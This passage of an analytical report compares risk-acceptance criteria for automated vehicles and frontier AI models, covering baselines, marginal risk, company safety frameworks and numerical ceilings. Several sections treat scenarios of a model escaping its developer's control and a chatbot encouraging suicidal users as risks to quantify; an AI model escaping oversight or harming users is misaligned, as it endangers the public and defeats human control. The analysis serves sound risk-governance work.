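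The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the member countries object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation.

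The central principle of UNECE's draft global regulation on automated driving systems is that a system may not pose an unreasonable risk to safety and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Such a driver is skilled and attentive, so the benchmark excludes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This can make it much stricter than a comparison with average driving. In the earlier example, where impaired drivers caused 30% of fatal crashes, the fatal crash rate for unimpaired drivers was 29% below the average. A system 10% better than average would have a positive risk balance but would be much less safe than a careful driver.

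The UN rules do not give the benchmark a numerical value. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, explains that the draft relies on the manufacturer's safety case and sets no quantitative performance requirements. According to the meeting report in UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told governments that the rules depend less on strict pass-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in use.

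The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main US carmakers' association, supported the new rules but told NHTSA that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria", because nobody has defined the benchmark driver or how to demonstrate equivalence. The Alliance would prefer measurable requirements for particular scenarios.

The association also criticised a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that some collisions are unavoidable because of blocked sensors, other people's behaviour and the physics of braking. That is a good reason not to ban all collisions, but the clause covers only those the system's driving causes. A car that brakes as hard as it can for someone who jumps in front of it has not obviously caused the crash. Blocked sensors are a weaker excuse, because a careful driver who cannot see slows down or stops.

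A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the benchmark. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, a description of careful behaviour or both, with no option presumed better. If it uses a reference driver, it might simulate an attentive person in the same traffic and compare that driver's number of crashes with the system's. If it uses a description of behaviour, it might check whether the car slows down beside parked vehicles and keeps a safe distance.

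The two methods can give different results. A car with very fast brakes might pass close to parked vehicles at full speed and still hit fewer pedestrians than the simulated driver, so it would pass the crash comparison but fail the behaviour check.

### A crash no careful driver could avoid

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van, 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would cover 12.5 metres before braking, so the car would hit the child at 30 km/h. With the reaction time and brakes that the EU regulation assumes, an automated vehicle would stop in 7.9 metres, just short of the child.

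If an automated vehicle hits the child, the careful-driver standard excuses the crash, provided a careful driver would also have been travelling at 30 km/h. A driver who had noticed a school nearby might have driven more slowly. The child's injury counts in a positive risk balance whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

The difference matters more for a whole fleet. In the figures below, human drivers have 100 fatal crashes, 30 of which a careful driver could not have avoided. Both fleets cover the same distance in the same conditions.

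| | Unavoidable for a careful driver | Avoidable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Fleet A | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Fleet B | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Fleet A drives like a careful person and meets both standards. Fleet B reacts fast enough to prevent all 30 crashes that a careful driver could not, but it sometimes fails to detect a red light. It has a positive risk balance, with 40% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it fails the careful-driver standard because a careful person would have avoided the 60 crashes it causes.

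The careful-driver standard gives fleet A's developer no reason to prevent the remaining 30 crashes, even if a cheap software change would do so. ALARP would require the change, and the EU's rule on vehicles that cut in might also require it.

A system that matched a careful driver in every situation would also have a positive risk balance over the same journeys, since careful drivers crash less than average. But developers can test only a sample of situations, so a regulator using the careful-driver standard would still need accident statistics to find out whether the tests had missed a fault.

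### The UK's two conditions

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to assess whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

A vehicle could meet the aim of making the roads safer without being as safe as a careful driver. The automated car in the earlier example would do this if it replaced average driving, because its fatal crash rate was 20% below the average for all drivers but 12% above the rate for unimpaired ones.

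The reverse could happen if automated taxis attracted bus passengers. Suppose careful drivers cause four deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, automated taxis three and buses one. The taxis are safer than careful drivers, but each billion passenger-kilometres that moves from buses to taxis adds two deaths. These deaths would count under the Act's second aim but not in a comparison between drivers.

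The government called for evidence on the safety principles between June and September 2025 and planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. Before the principles can apply, ministers must consult interested groups and lay the statement of principles before Parliament. The Act's general aims do not specify how officials should measure a careful driver or how large an improvement in road safety is enough.

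### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo has had to turn such general terms into decisions about particular software releases. Before each release, its staff review the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues describe:

| Criterion | How Waymo judges it |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Comparison with a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive person |
| Predicted collision risk | Comparison with adjusted human crash rates |
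| Impeded progress | Target rates for improper stops, stranded cars and delays to others |
| Compliance with traffic rules | Passing scores and target rates |
| Interactions with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users | Mostly expert analysis against targets that depend on the context |
| High-severity situations | Coverage of foreseeable severe scenarios and the car's performance in them |
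| System safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, conservative severity estimates, risk management, field safety | Mostly whether staff have found, assessed and dealt with risks |

The first two criteria correspond to the two kinds of human benchmark. In collision avoidance tests, other road users start a conflict, and Waymo compares its system's response with the reference driver's. Waymo adds up the results within each group of similar scenarios, so the system can do worse than the reference driver in some of them and still pass. But each group covers conflicts with either vehicles or vulnerable road users, not both, so good results with lorries cannot make up for bad results with cyclists.

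Waymo predicts collision risk by combining crashes and near misses from testing and past operation with simulations of what could have happened. Reviewers compare the result with human crash rates. They also consider how certain the difference is, whether the new release does worse than earlier ones, and how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter. They could therefore have concerns about a release that does better than human drivers but worse than the previous version. GAMAB would have the same effect if the previous version were the reference system.

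Several criteria do not measure driving. Under the risk management criterion, for example, any risk that stays above "very low" after engineers try to reduce it goes on a list, and someone must resolve it by a deadline. Like ALARP, this requires staff to keep working on known risks, but it has no published test of cost against benefit.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks after discussing which measures can combine different risks. Until then, Waymo's reviewers form an overall judgement instead of adding up the risks.

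Approving a release also involves deciding how widely to use it. Waymo can exclude dense fog, limit the total distance, favour some cities or send the software to a few cars first. At 17 million miles a month, the whole fleet would have about 64 injury crashes a month if the release crashed at the human benchmark rate of 3.77 per million miles. If only 5% of the fleet used it, those cars would have about three. That would still give Waymo some evidence of a problem, because at the fleet's usual rate they would have about one injury crash every two months.

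### Who chooses and who checks

| Rules | Who sets the criterion | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Developer | An outside assessor only if a customer or regulator asks for one |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Manufacturer | Approval authority or a technical service acting for it |
| EU tests for valet parking | Approval authority | Approval authority or its technical service |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Manufacturer, within the careful-driver standard | Approval authority |
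| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Government, through the safety principles | Government |
| Waymo's releases | Waymo's Safety Board | Waymo's own staff |

Under the EU regulation, the authority uses spot checks and tests to verify that the safety argument meets the requirements and that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. By approving the vehicle, the authority accepts the vehicle's residual risk for entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for the system's safety throughout its lifetime.

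The authority therefore has to judge a criterion that the manufacturer chose, mostly using the manufacturer's own evidence. It can reject a bad argument, but it may not notice what the argument leaves out. For example, a manufacturer might compare its city shuttle with old diesel buses and provide accurate statistics for them. To see the problem with this comparison, the authority would have to know that the city's newer buses have fewer accidents.

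In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be objective. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that the UN text's rules on safety cases and safety management go beyond what federal standards normally cover, because they regulate a company's internal processes. Without those rules, however, a regulator would have little to examine before a release, because the UN text contains hardly any numbers to test against.

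At Waymo, the specialists responsible for each method propose targets, a committee of senior managers reviews them, and the Safety Board approves the targets and the release. Waymo fixes the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after seeing a bad result. A separate team writes the safety case and questions the methods. But all of these people work for the company, which loses money if it delays a release.

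### When two criteria disagree

Some rules require a system to meet several criteria at once, so the strictest one determines whether it is acceptable. The UN principle, for example, requires a car to be free of unreasonable risk and to meet the careful-driver standard. Robotaxis that roll through stop signs would therefore fail even if they reduced pedestrian deaths by 90%.

If the manufacturer can choose between criteria, it has a reason to pick the most lenient. The EU's indicative figure allows a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h one death per 150 million km. If the local buses have one death per 300 million km, a shuttle that only just met the figure would be twice as dangerous. The approval authority should then follow the regulation's definition of unreasonable risk, which is binding, unlike the figure, but it can do so only with reliable data on the buses.

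None of Waymo's criteria outranks the others, and one failed indicator seldom decides whether a version is released, although single events have blocked releases. Suppose a new version is likely to have 10% fewer collisions but to leave twice as many cars stranded near freeway exits. The Safety Board could hold it back, approve it only in cities where the cars stay away from freeways, or decide that the reduction in collisions outweighs the extra obstruction. Favarò and colleagues give no rule for choosing, so two boards with the same evidence could reach different decisions.

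## Frontier models: comparison with an existing baseline

Waymo's staff can compare a release with human drivers because people already live with the risk of ordinary driving, analysts can count crashes per million miles, and a robotaxi ride usually takes the place of a ride with a human driver. Any relative criterion, whether GAMAB or positive risk balance, needs the same three things:

- a reference system that does the same job and whose risk people accept;
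- harm that analysts can count per unit of use;
- a new system whose risk replaces the old risk instead of adding to it.

Some uses of frontier models meet these conditions. The models as a whole do not, and neither do their most dangerous uses.

The same frontier model can write software, answer a question about a rash and plan a holiday, and each of these tasks has a different predecessor. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) recommends comparing AI with an equivalent or nearly equivalent process where possible, but no existing product does everything a frontier model does. Where the worst harms have a predecessor, people have not accepted its risk. Before AI models, someone who wanted to make a nerve agent needed textbooks, a search engine and perhaps a corrupt chemist, and governments try to block that route. *A Methodology for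 Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which estimates how much risk language models add, notes that scenarios in which a model escapes its developer's control have no baseline.

Risk can be measured per kilometre for cars because danger rises roughly with distance, but no unit of AI use works as well for catastrophic misuse. Suppose a model answers a trillion questions in a year and helps one group carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is one death per billion questions. If people had asked another trillion harmless questions, the rate would be half as high, although an attack would be no less likely. Harm from bad health advice is easier to measure per user, because more users mean more people who might follow it. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as the expected harm over a given period rather than per use, and notes that it depends on how the model is deployed as well as on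 the model itself. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with access to a power company's network.

A robotaxi trip replaces the risk of driving the same trip, but a new AI model rarely removes an existing risk. Textbooks and earlier models remain available, and nobody can recall an open-weight model because anyone can download its parameters. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second model with the same risk could double the total probability, yet it would pass a comparison with the first. A second metro line also adds deaths, but mostly among passengers who benefit from the line, whereas the victims of an engineered epidemic may never have used the model that helped to cause it.

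### Where the comparison works: medical diagnosis

Medical diagnosis allows a comparison with an existing baseline because researchers can measure physicians' error rate and a model's diagnosis can replace a physician's. *Building Medical Superintelligence*, by Microsoft AI, describes such a comparison, which Microsoft published in the journal *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On the more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Over 1,000 cases, that would be 200 wrong diagnoses instead of 530. If every error counts the same, the system satisfies both GAMAB and positive risk balance.

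However, errors differ in severity. Suppose 2% of the physicians' errors are fatal, because most involve confusing two minor illnesses, while 6% of the system's errors are fatal. The physicians' errors would then cause about 11 deaths per 1,000 cases and the system's 12. The system would fail a comparison based on deaths, even though it would make 62% fewer errors.

The choice of physicians as a baseline matters as much as the choice of drivers does for cars. Generalists working through simulated cases may do better or worse than a real emergency department, where a doctor can call a specialist or keep a patient overnight for observation. A hospital that wants to replace its current practice has to compare the system with that practice, not with one doctor working alone.

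Measuring current practice is harder than marking a test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, explain that the correct answer is often unavailable for both the new system and the old one, because outcomes come late or never, checking is expensive, or records are incomplete. A patient who goes home with the wrong diagnosis and recovers anyway may never appear in the hospital's statistics, so the hospital may not know how often its physicians are wrong. Chen and colleagues add that people often consider a long-standing system safe merely by convention.

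Introducing the model step by step can help us learn more. *Statistical Scenario Modelling* compares a process without AI, one with AI in some steps, and one with AI in every feasible step. A hospital could first let the model suggest tests while physicians make the diagnosis, then check whether harm to patients changes before extending the model's use.

A good result would still cover only diagnosis. If the system runs on a general-purpose model, that model might also help someone alter a virus, and the error rate of emergency physicians is not a baseline for that risk. Hospitals that use the same model would also have its faults in common, so a bad update could cause the same wrong diagnosis in all of them on the same day, just as it could cause the same error across a fleet of cars.

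### Marginal risk

For dangerous uses, AI companies mostly rely on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline:

marginal risk = R(world with the model) − R(baseline)

Williams and colleagues cite GAMAB as a prominent example of this idea in European transport regulation. But GAMAB compares two systems and permits no increase in risk, while marginal risk compares two states of the world, and companies usually tolerate a small increase under it. An advantage of comparing states of the world for AI is that it counts the risk a new model adds to existing dangers.

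Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. Suppose an evaluator asks 200 novices to plan a step in making a weapon and gives half of them access to the model. If 15 succeed with the model and 10 succeed without it, the model has raised the success rate by half. The evaluator can estimate this increase without knowing how many people would try to make the weapon.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the yearly probability of a catastrophic attack would be 1% without any AI models, is 1.5% with today's models, and will be 1.55% once a new model comes out.

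| Baseline | Compared with | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| No model | People with textbooks, search engines and expert help | 55% |
| Existing tools, including AI models | Everything available today | 3% |
| One rival's model, equally capable and with weaker safeguards | The rival's model alone | None, or a decrease |

Depending on the baseline, the developer could truthfully describe the same release as a large increase, a small increase or an improvement. Williams and colleagues list other baselines, including the company's own previous model and the models available at a past date.

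### What company frameworks use

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe when a company considers a model dangerous and what it will do about it. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks compare the company's models, explicitly or implicitly, with competitors' models.

Under Amazon's February 2025 framework, the company assesses whether a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks more than public research or existing tools, such as internet search, already do. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, explicitly counts available open-weight models as existing tools. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company apply weaker security to a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

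Meta's framework, also from February 2025, treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Taken literally, this test fails when two companies have equally dangerous models. Each could point out that an attacker would use the other's model instead, so neither model would be critical. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning with a legal problem in which a worker is exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold every owner liable.

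In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a clause that allows it to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

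Staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition by itself. If the rival blocks 50% of dangerous requests, a company that now blocks 99% could drop to 60% and still meet it. The company would then let through 40 dangerous requests in every 100 instead of one. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and the company itself judges whether it has met that condition.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic at first committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By May 2025 its policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole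 industry should do.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, keeps this separation. The company says it cannot on its own commit to the industry-wide recommendations, but it has committed to staying in line with them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this has not yet happened.

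### When a rival's model makes safeguards pointless

The argument for these clauses is reasonable in a simple case. If anyone can download a model that gives full instructions for an attack, a second model that refuses to give them protects nobody, and its developer might do more good by spending the money elsewhere.

To rely on this argument, a company must establish that its rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not change total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably establish any of this. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in public and keep some safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to believe its rival is careless.

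Relaxing a model's safeguards to match a rival's leaves total misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using both. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Forty know about a poorly protected open-weight model and have the hardware to run it. The other 60 try a famous chatbot, which refuses. If the chatbot's developer relaxes its safeguards to match the open-weight model's, the number of people who can get help rises from 40 to as many as 100, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than the model that was already available. Some of the original 40 may also need both models to succeed, for instance if one plans better and the other writes better code.

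The argument fails more clearly for accidents. If one chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users, a second with the same fault still endangers its own users, however many people the first has harmed. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline reduce its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

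The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains a provision much closer to GAMAB. The European Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, and CSET describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the Code's safety and security part is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The full text, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers what the AI Act calls systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer may argue, separately for each risk, that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

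A model can serve as the reference if:

1. it was on the market before the Code's publication, or its developer has completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models;
2. the developer making the comparison knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models;
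3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then has to show that:

1. it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
2. the new model scores no higher on quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
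3. it knows of no difference between the models that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The comparison must include a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must justify its choice of reference and its claim of similarity.

In return, the developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test the new model for that risk, give outside evaluators free access to it after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model is similarly safe for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the updates it would otherwise send the AI Office at least every six months for its most capable models. The developer still has to assess the risks itself, report to the AI Office before or shortly after release, and report serious incidents.

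The required argument resembles a GAMAB comparison without numbers. But STRMTG requires the developer to justify its claim that its list of differences is complete, whereas the Code covers only differences the developer knows of. Outside testers are most likely to find an unknown difference, and the Code no longer requires them once the developer claims the models are similar.

Under the condition on capabilities, a model that is clearly more capable than any before it cannot qualify, however good its safeguards are. The provision mainly helps with cheaper or slightly revised versions of existing models, for which repeating every external test would add little.

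### Did anyone accept the reference model's risk?

STRMTG wants a reference system to have at least two years of good results, but the Code sets no minimum period. Its drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market when the Code appeared. Anthropic had released its model on 22 May 2025, only seven weeks earlier.

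Anthropic was also unsure how dangerous the model was. Williams and colleagues report that the company released it with stricter protections before determining whether it had passed the threshold that required them. This was a cautious decision, but it shows that a model could be on the market before July 2025 without anyone having established its risk, let alone the public having accepted it.

Newer models can become references only after a full assessment. In that assessment, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. The AI Office must have received the report but need not have approved it. A metro operator that proposes a reference under the French rules at least faces an independent assessor.

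Under the Code, a reference model loses its status if evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. Any developer that relied on it then has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. This works for faults that show up in use. But a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk of a rare one is acceptable, just as two years of shuttle rides without a death are weak evidence that the shuttle is safe. Comparison with a reference model avoids repeated tests, but it establishes only that a new model is no worse than an old one whose risk the developer judged acceptable or nobody judged at all.

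A separate clause uses other companies' models as the baseline. Developers need not meet the Code's security requirements for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain little by stealing it, since a more capable model is free to download. The clause does not require the open-weight model's own risk to be acceptable.

### Ten small steps

If every model's baseline is the one before it, small increases in risk add up. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, warn that each model may then look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. For example, suppose that each new release is 5% riskier than the last:

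| Releases after the starting model | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |
| 20 | 5% | 165% |

All twenty models would pass a rule that allowed each to be up to 10% riskier than its predecessor. If the rule instead compared each model with the starting model, the second release would fail because it would be 10.25% riskier than that baseline.

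GAMAB would not allow a measured 5% increase in risk, so risk can drift upward under it only when the data are imprecise. A marginal-risk rule can let total risk rise even with perfect measurements, because it allows a small increase each time. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that using existing models as the baseline could let overall risk grow exponentially. At 5% per release, risk would double about every 14 releases, which could take little more than a year if the industry as a whole released one such model a month.

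The same problem could develop more slowly under the Code of Practice. A model that qualifies as similarly safe can become a reference model once its developer has completed the assessment and submitted the report. Developers may disregard a minor gain in capability in each comparison, and the Code does not require them to compare the new model with the first one in the chain.

Nobody has measured the 5%, and risk could also fall from one release to the next if safeguards improve faster than capabilities. But if a company publishes only the latest change, outsiders can't tell whether the total has gone up or down. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries, which use a stable baseline. AI developers' baselines differ from company to company and shift over time.

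### Fixing the baseline

The obvious reply is to fix the baseline at a specific point in time, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls a "static historical standard". Anthropic's current policy already does this for one danger. The test is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

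Whoever sets the baseline has to specify what it contains as well as its date. The models of 2023 could already write code and explain chemistry, so a baseline that includes them is riskier than one without language models. Developers would also have to keep the old models available for testing. If a company develops a better test of hacking ability in 2027 but has already shut down its 2023 model, it can't compare that model's score with those of newer models.

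The comparison also requires an estimate of the baseline's risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* takes a world without language models as its baseline and relies on historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by low-skilled criminals to espionage by the most capable attackers. For each kind, it estimates each factor that determines the harm, first without AI and then with every attacker making full use of it.

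A simplified ransomware example, with invented figures, shows how this works:

| | Without AI | With current models | With a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Share that succeed | 10% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Yearly loss | $100 million | $288 million | $302 million |

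The new model increases current losses by 5%, but losses with it are three times those without AI. Police reports and insurance claims can help check the first column, but there is little to check it against for a biological attack that has never happened.

Risks also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If companies back up their data more carefully, ransomware losses without AI might fall from $100 million to $70 million. A baseline fixed in 2023 would then be too lenient, much as the safety record of human drivers from ten years ago would be for a new car. Whoever maintains the baseline could update it for better backups and still leave out AI, but the new figure would be an estimate, because losses in a world without AI can no longer be observed.

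Even with a fixed baseline, there must be a limit on the total increase in risk, and someone must add up the contributions to apply it. If six developers each raise risk by 5% of the original level, each can truthfully report 5% while the total rises by 30%. Several robotaxi fleets sharing one MEM ceiling face the same problem. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, though one company's reports cannot provide the industry's total. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic is meant to be candid in these reports about a model's absolute risk, even when the model adds little to the risk rivals' models already pose.

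A fixed baseline also has a drawback. Suppose the agreed limit is a 50% increase in the risk of an attack over 2023, and an open-weight model has already raised that risk by 60%. A rule based on the total would block a well-protected new model that adds only 1%, although blocking it would leave the risk almost unchanged. Companies can reasonably use today's risk as the baseline when deciding whether one more release makes a difference. Regulators also need the fixed baseline to see when the total has risen so far that the whole industry, including developers of open-weight models, has to change its practices.

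Fixing the baseline makes no difference for loss of control. The risk without AI models is zero, so any model with a real chance of escaping control fails a strict comparison. A regulator who wants to permit some risk therefore has to set an absolute limit.

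## Frontier models: fixed ceilings and ALARP

An absolute limit needs no baseline, so a regulator could apply one even to loss of control. MEM is the obvious candidate, with its original ceiling of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year.

### One event that kills everyone

Suppose the only harm a model could do was to cause an event that killed everyone. Each person's yearly risk of dying from the model would then equal the yearly probability of the event. MEM would therefore allow the event a probability of one in 100,000 a year. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is an average of 82,000 deaths a year. The limit updated for recent mortality rates, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, would still allow an average of about 20,000.

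A technology that exposed everyone to the same level of risk through ordinary accidents would also kill 82,000 people a year on average. But it would kill roughly that many every year, so investigators could find the causes and regulators could tighten the rules. In almost every year, the single event would not happen and nobody would die. If it did happen, nobody would be left to learn from it, and no later generations would be born. Individual risk is the same in both cases because it measures only how likely one person is to die.

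MEM does lower its limit for accidents that kill many people. In the earlier example, it falls from 10⁻⁵ once an accident kills more than 100 people, with an exponent k of 2. A lower k would mean less aversion to large accidents. Extending the curve to 8.2 billion deaths gives very different limits for different values of k:

| k above 100 deaths | Yearly limit for an event that kills everyone | Average deaths per year |
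|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 82,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 9 |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.001 |

With a k of 2, the reduction fixes the fault, since it allows the event only about once in 8 trillion years. But the highest and lowest limits in the table differ by a factor of 82 million. The example's curve stops at accidents with 10,000 deaths, and there is no particular reason to extend it at the same slope to an event almost a million times larger.

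*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of regulatory limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranges from 10⁻⁶, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Limits on individual risk vary much less, so regulators disagree most about large accidents, which matter most for frontier AI.

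### A twentieth of the natural extinction risk

MEM's baseline is the death rate of the age group least likely to die. The closest equivalent for humanity as a whole is the rate of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Nobody can observe this rate, but *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives an upper limit from how long humans have already survived.

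If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the same formula that gives the test distances for cars. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 87,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be only 10%. At one in 14,000, it would be one in a million. The genus *Homo* has a longer record of about two million years, which gives a stricter bound. Dividing each bound by 20, as MEM does, gives these ceilings:

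| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the bound | Upper bound per year | A twentieth of it | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* | 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 29,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 4,700 |
| Genus *Homo* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 470 |

The bounds may be too low, because only a species that has survived can calculate them, and its long record may partly reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species needs before it can study its own past. In the simplest model, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if it is almost impossible for a species to reach that point early, for example because every species needs the same fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which the researchers consider implausible.

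These figures are upper bounds, whereas MEM's baseline is a measured death rate, and this is a more serious problem for a regulator. If the true natural rate were 10⁻⁸ a year, a ceiling of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ would allow AI to add 57 times the natural risk rather than 5% of it. The ceiling also rises as the regulator demands more certainty that the bound is correct, so the first row of the table, which has the most certain bound, allows the most deaths.

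The bounds exclude risks that people create, and according to the paper, the survival record offers no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological war. If a regulator added those risks to the baseline, the ceiling for AI would rise whenever the danger of nuclear war rose, much as MEM's ceiling rises when the roads become more dangerous for children.

### Dividing the allowance

If all of frontier AI counts as one technical system, its developers must share one allowance, as robotaxi companies might under MEM. Suppose the allowance is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ a year and ten developers each have four models in use. Equal shares would give each model 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ a year, or about one chance in 70 million.

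Giving each model an equal share of the allowance would reward companies for splitting one model into several, and giving each company an equal share would entitle a start-up with a weak model to the same share as the largest laboratory. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so each one keeps using its share every year after release. If developers released ten such models a year, each with one of the 40 shares, the models would use up the whole allowance in four years unless better defences made the older ones less dangerous.

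The regulator also has to divide the allowance among dangers, or let developers do so. Koessler and colleagues report that US authorities once set a separate limit of 30 × 10⁻⁶ for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. The authorities later replaced these with a single limit of 10⁻⁴, which is about the same in total but lets an operator offset a higher risk from debris with a lower risk from gas. A single limit for AI would similarly let a developer offset a higher risk of biological attack with a lower risk of losing control of the model, if it could estimate both.

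### Published figures

Two papers from 2024 give numerical limits for frontier AI, but only as illustrations. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for a widely available model. It defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ or more that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators set a limit for each kind of danger and that developers have to prove they are below it. The paper's examples are:

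| Danger | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons, cyberattacks, other major threats to national security, widespread loss of control | 1 in 100,000 |
| Misinformation, discrimination | 1 in 10,000 |
| Concentration of power, economic shock | 1 in 1,000 |

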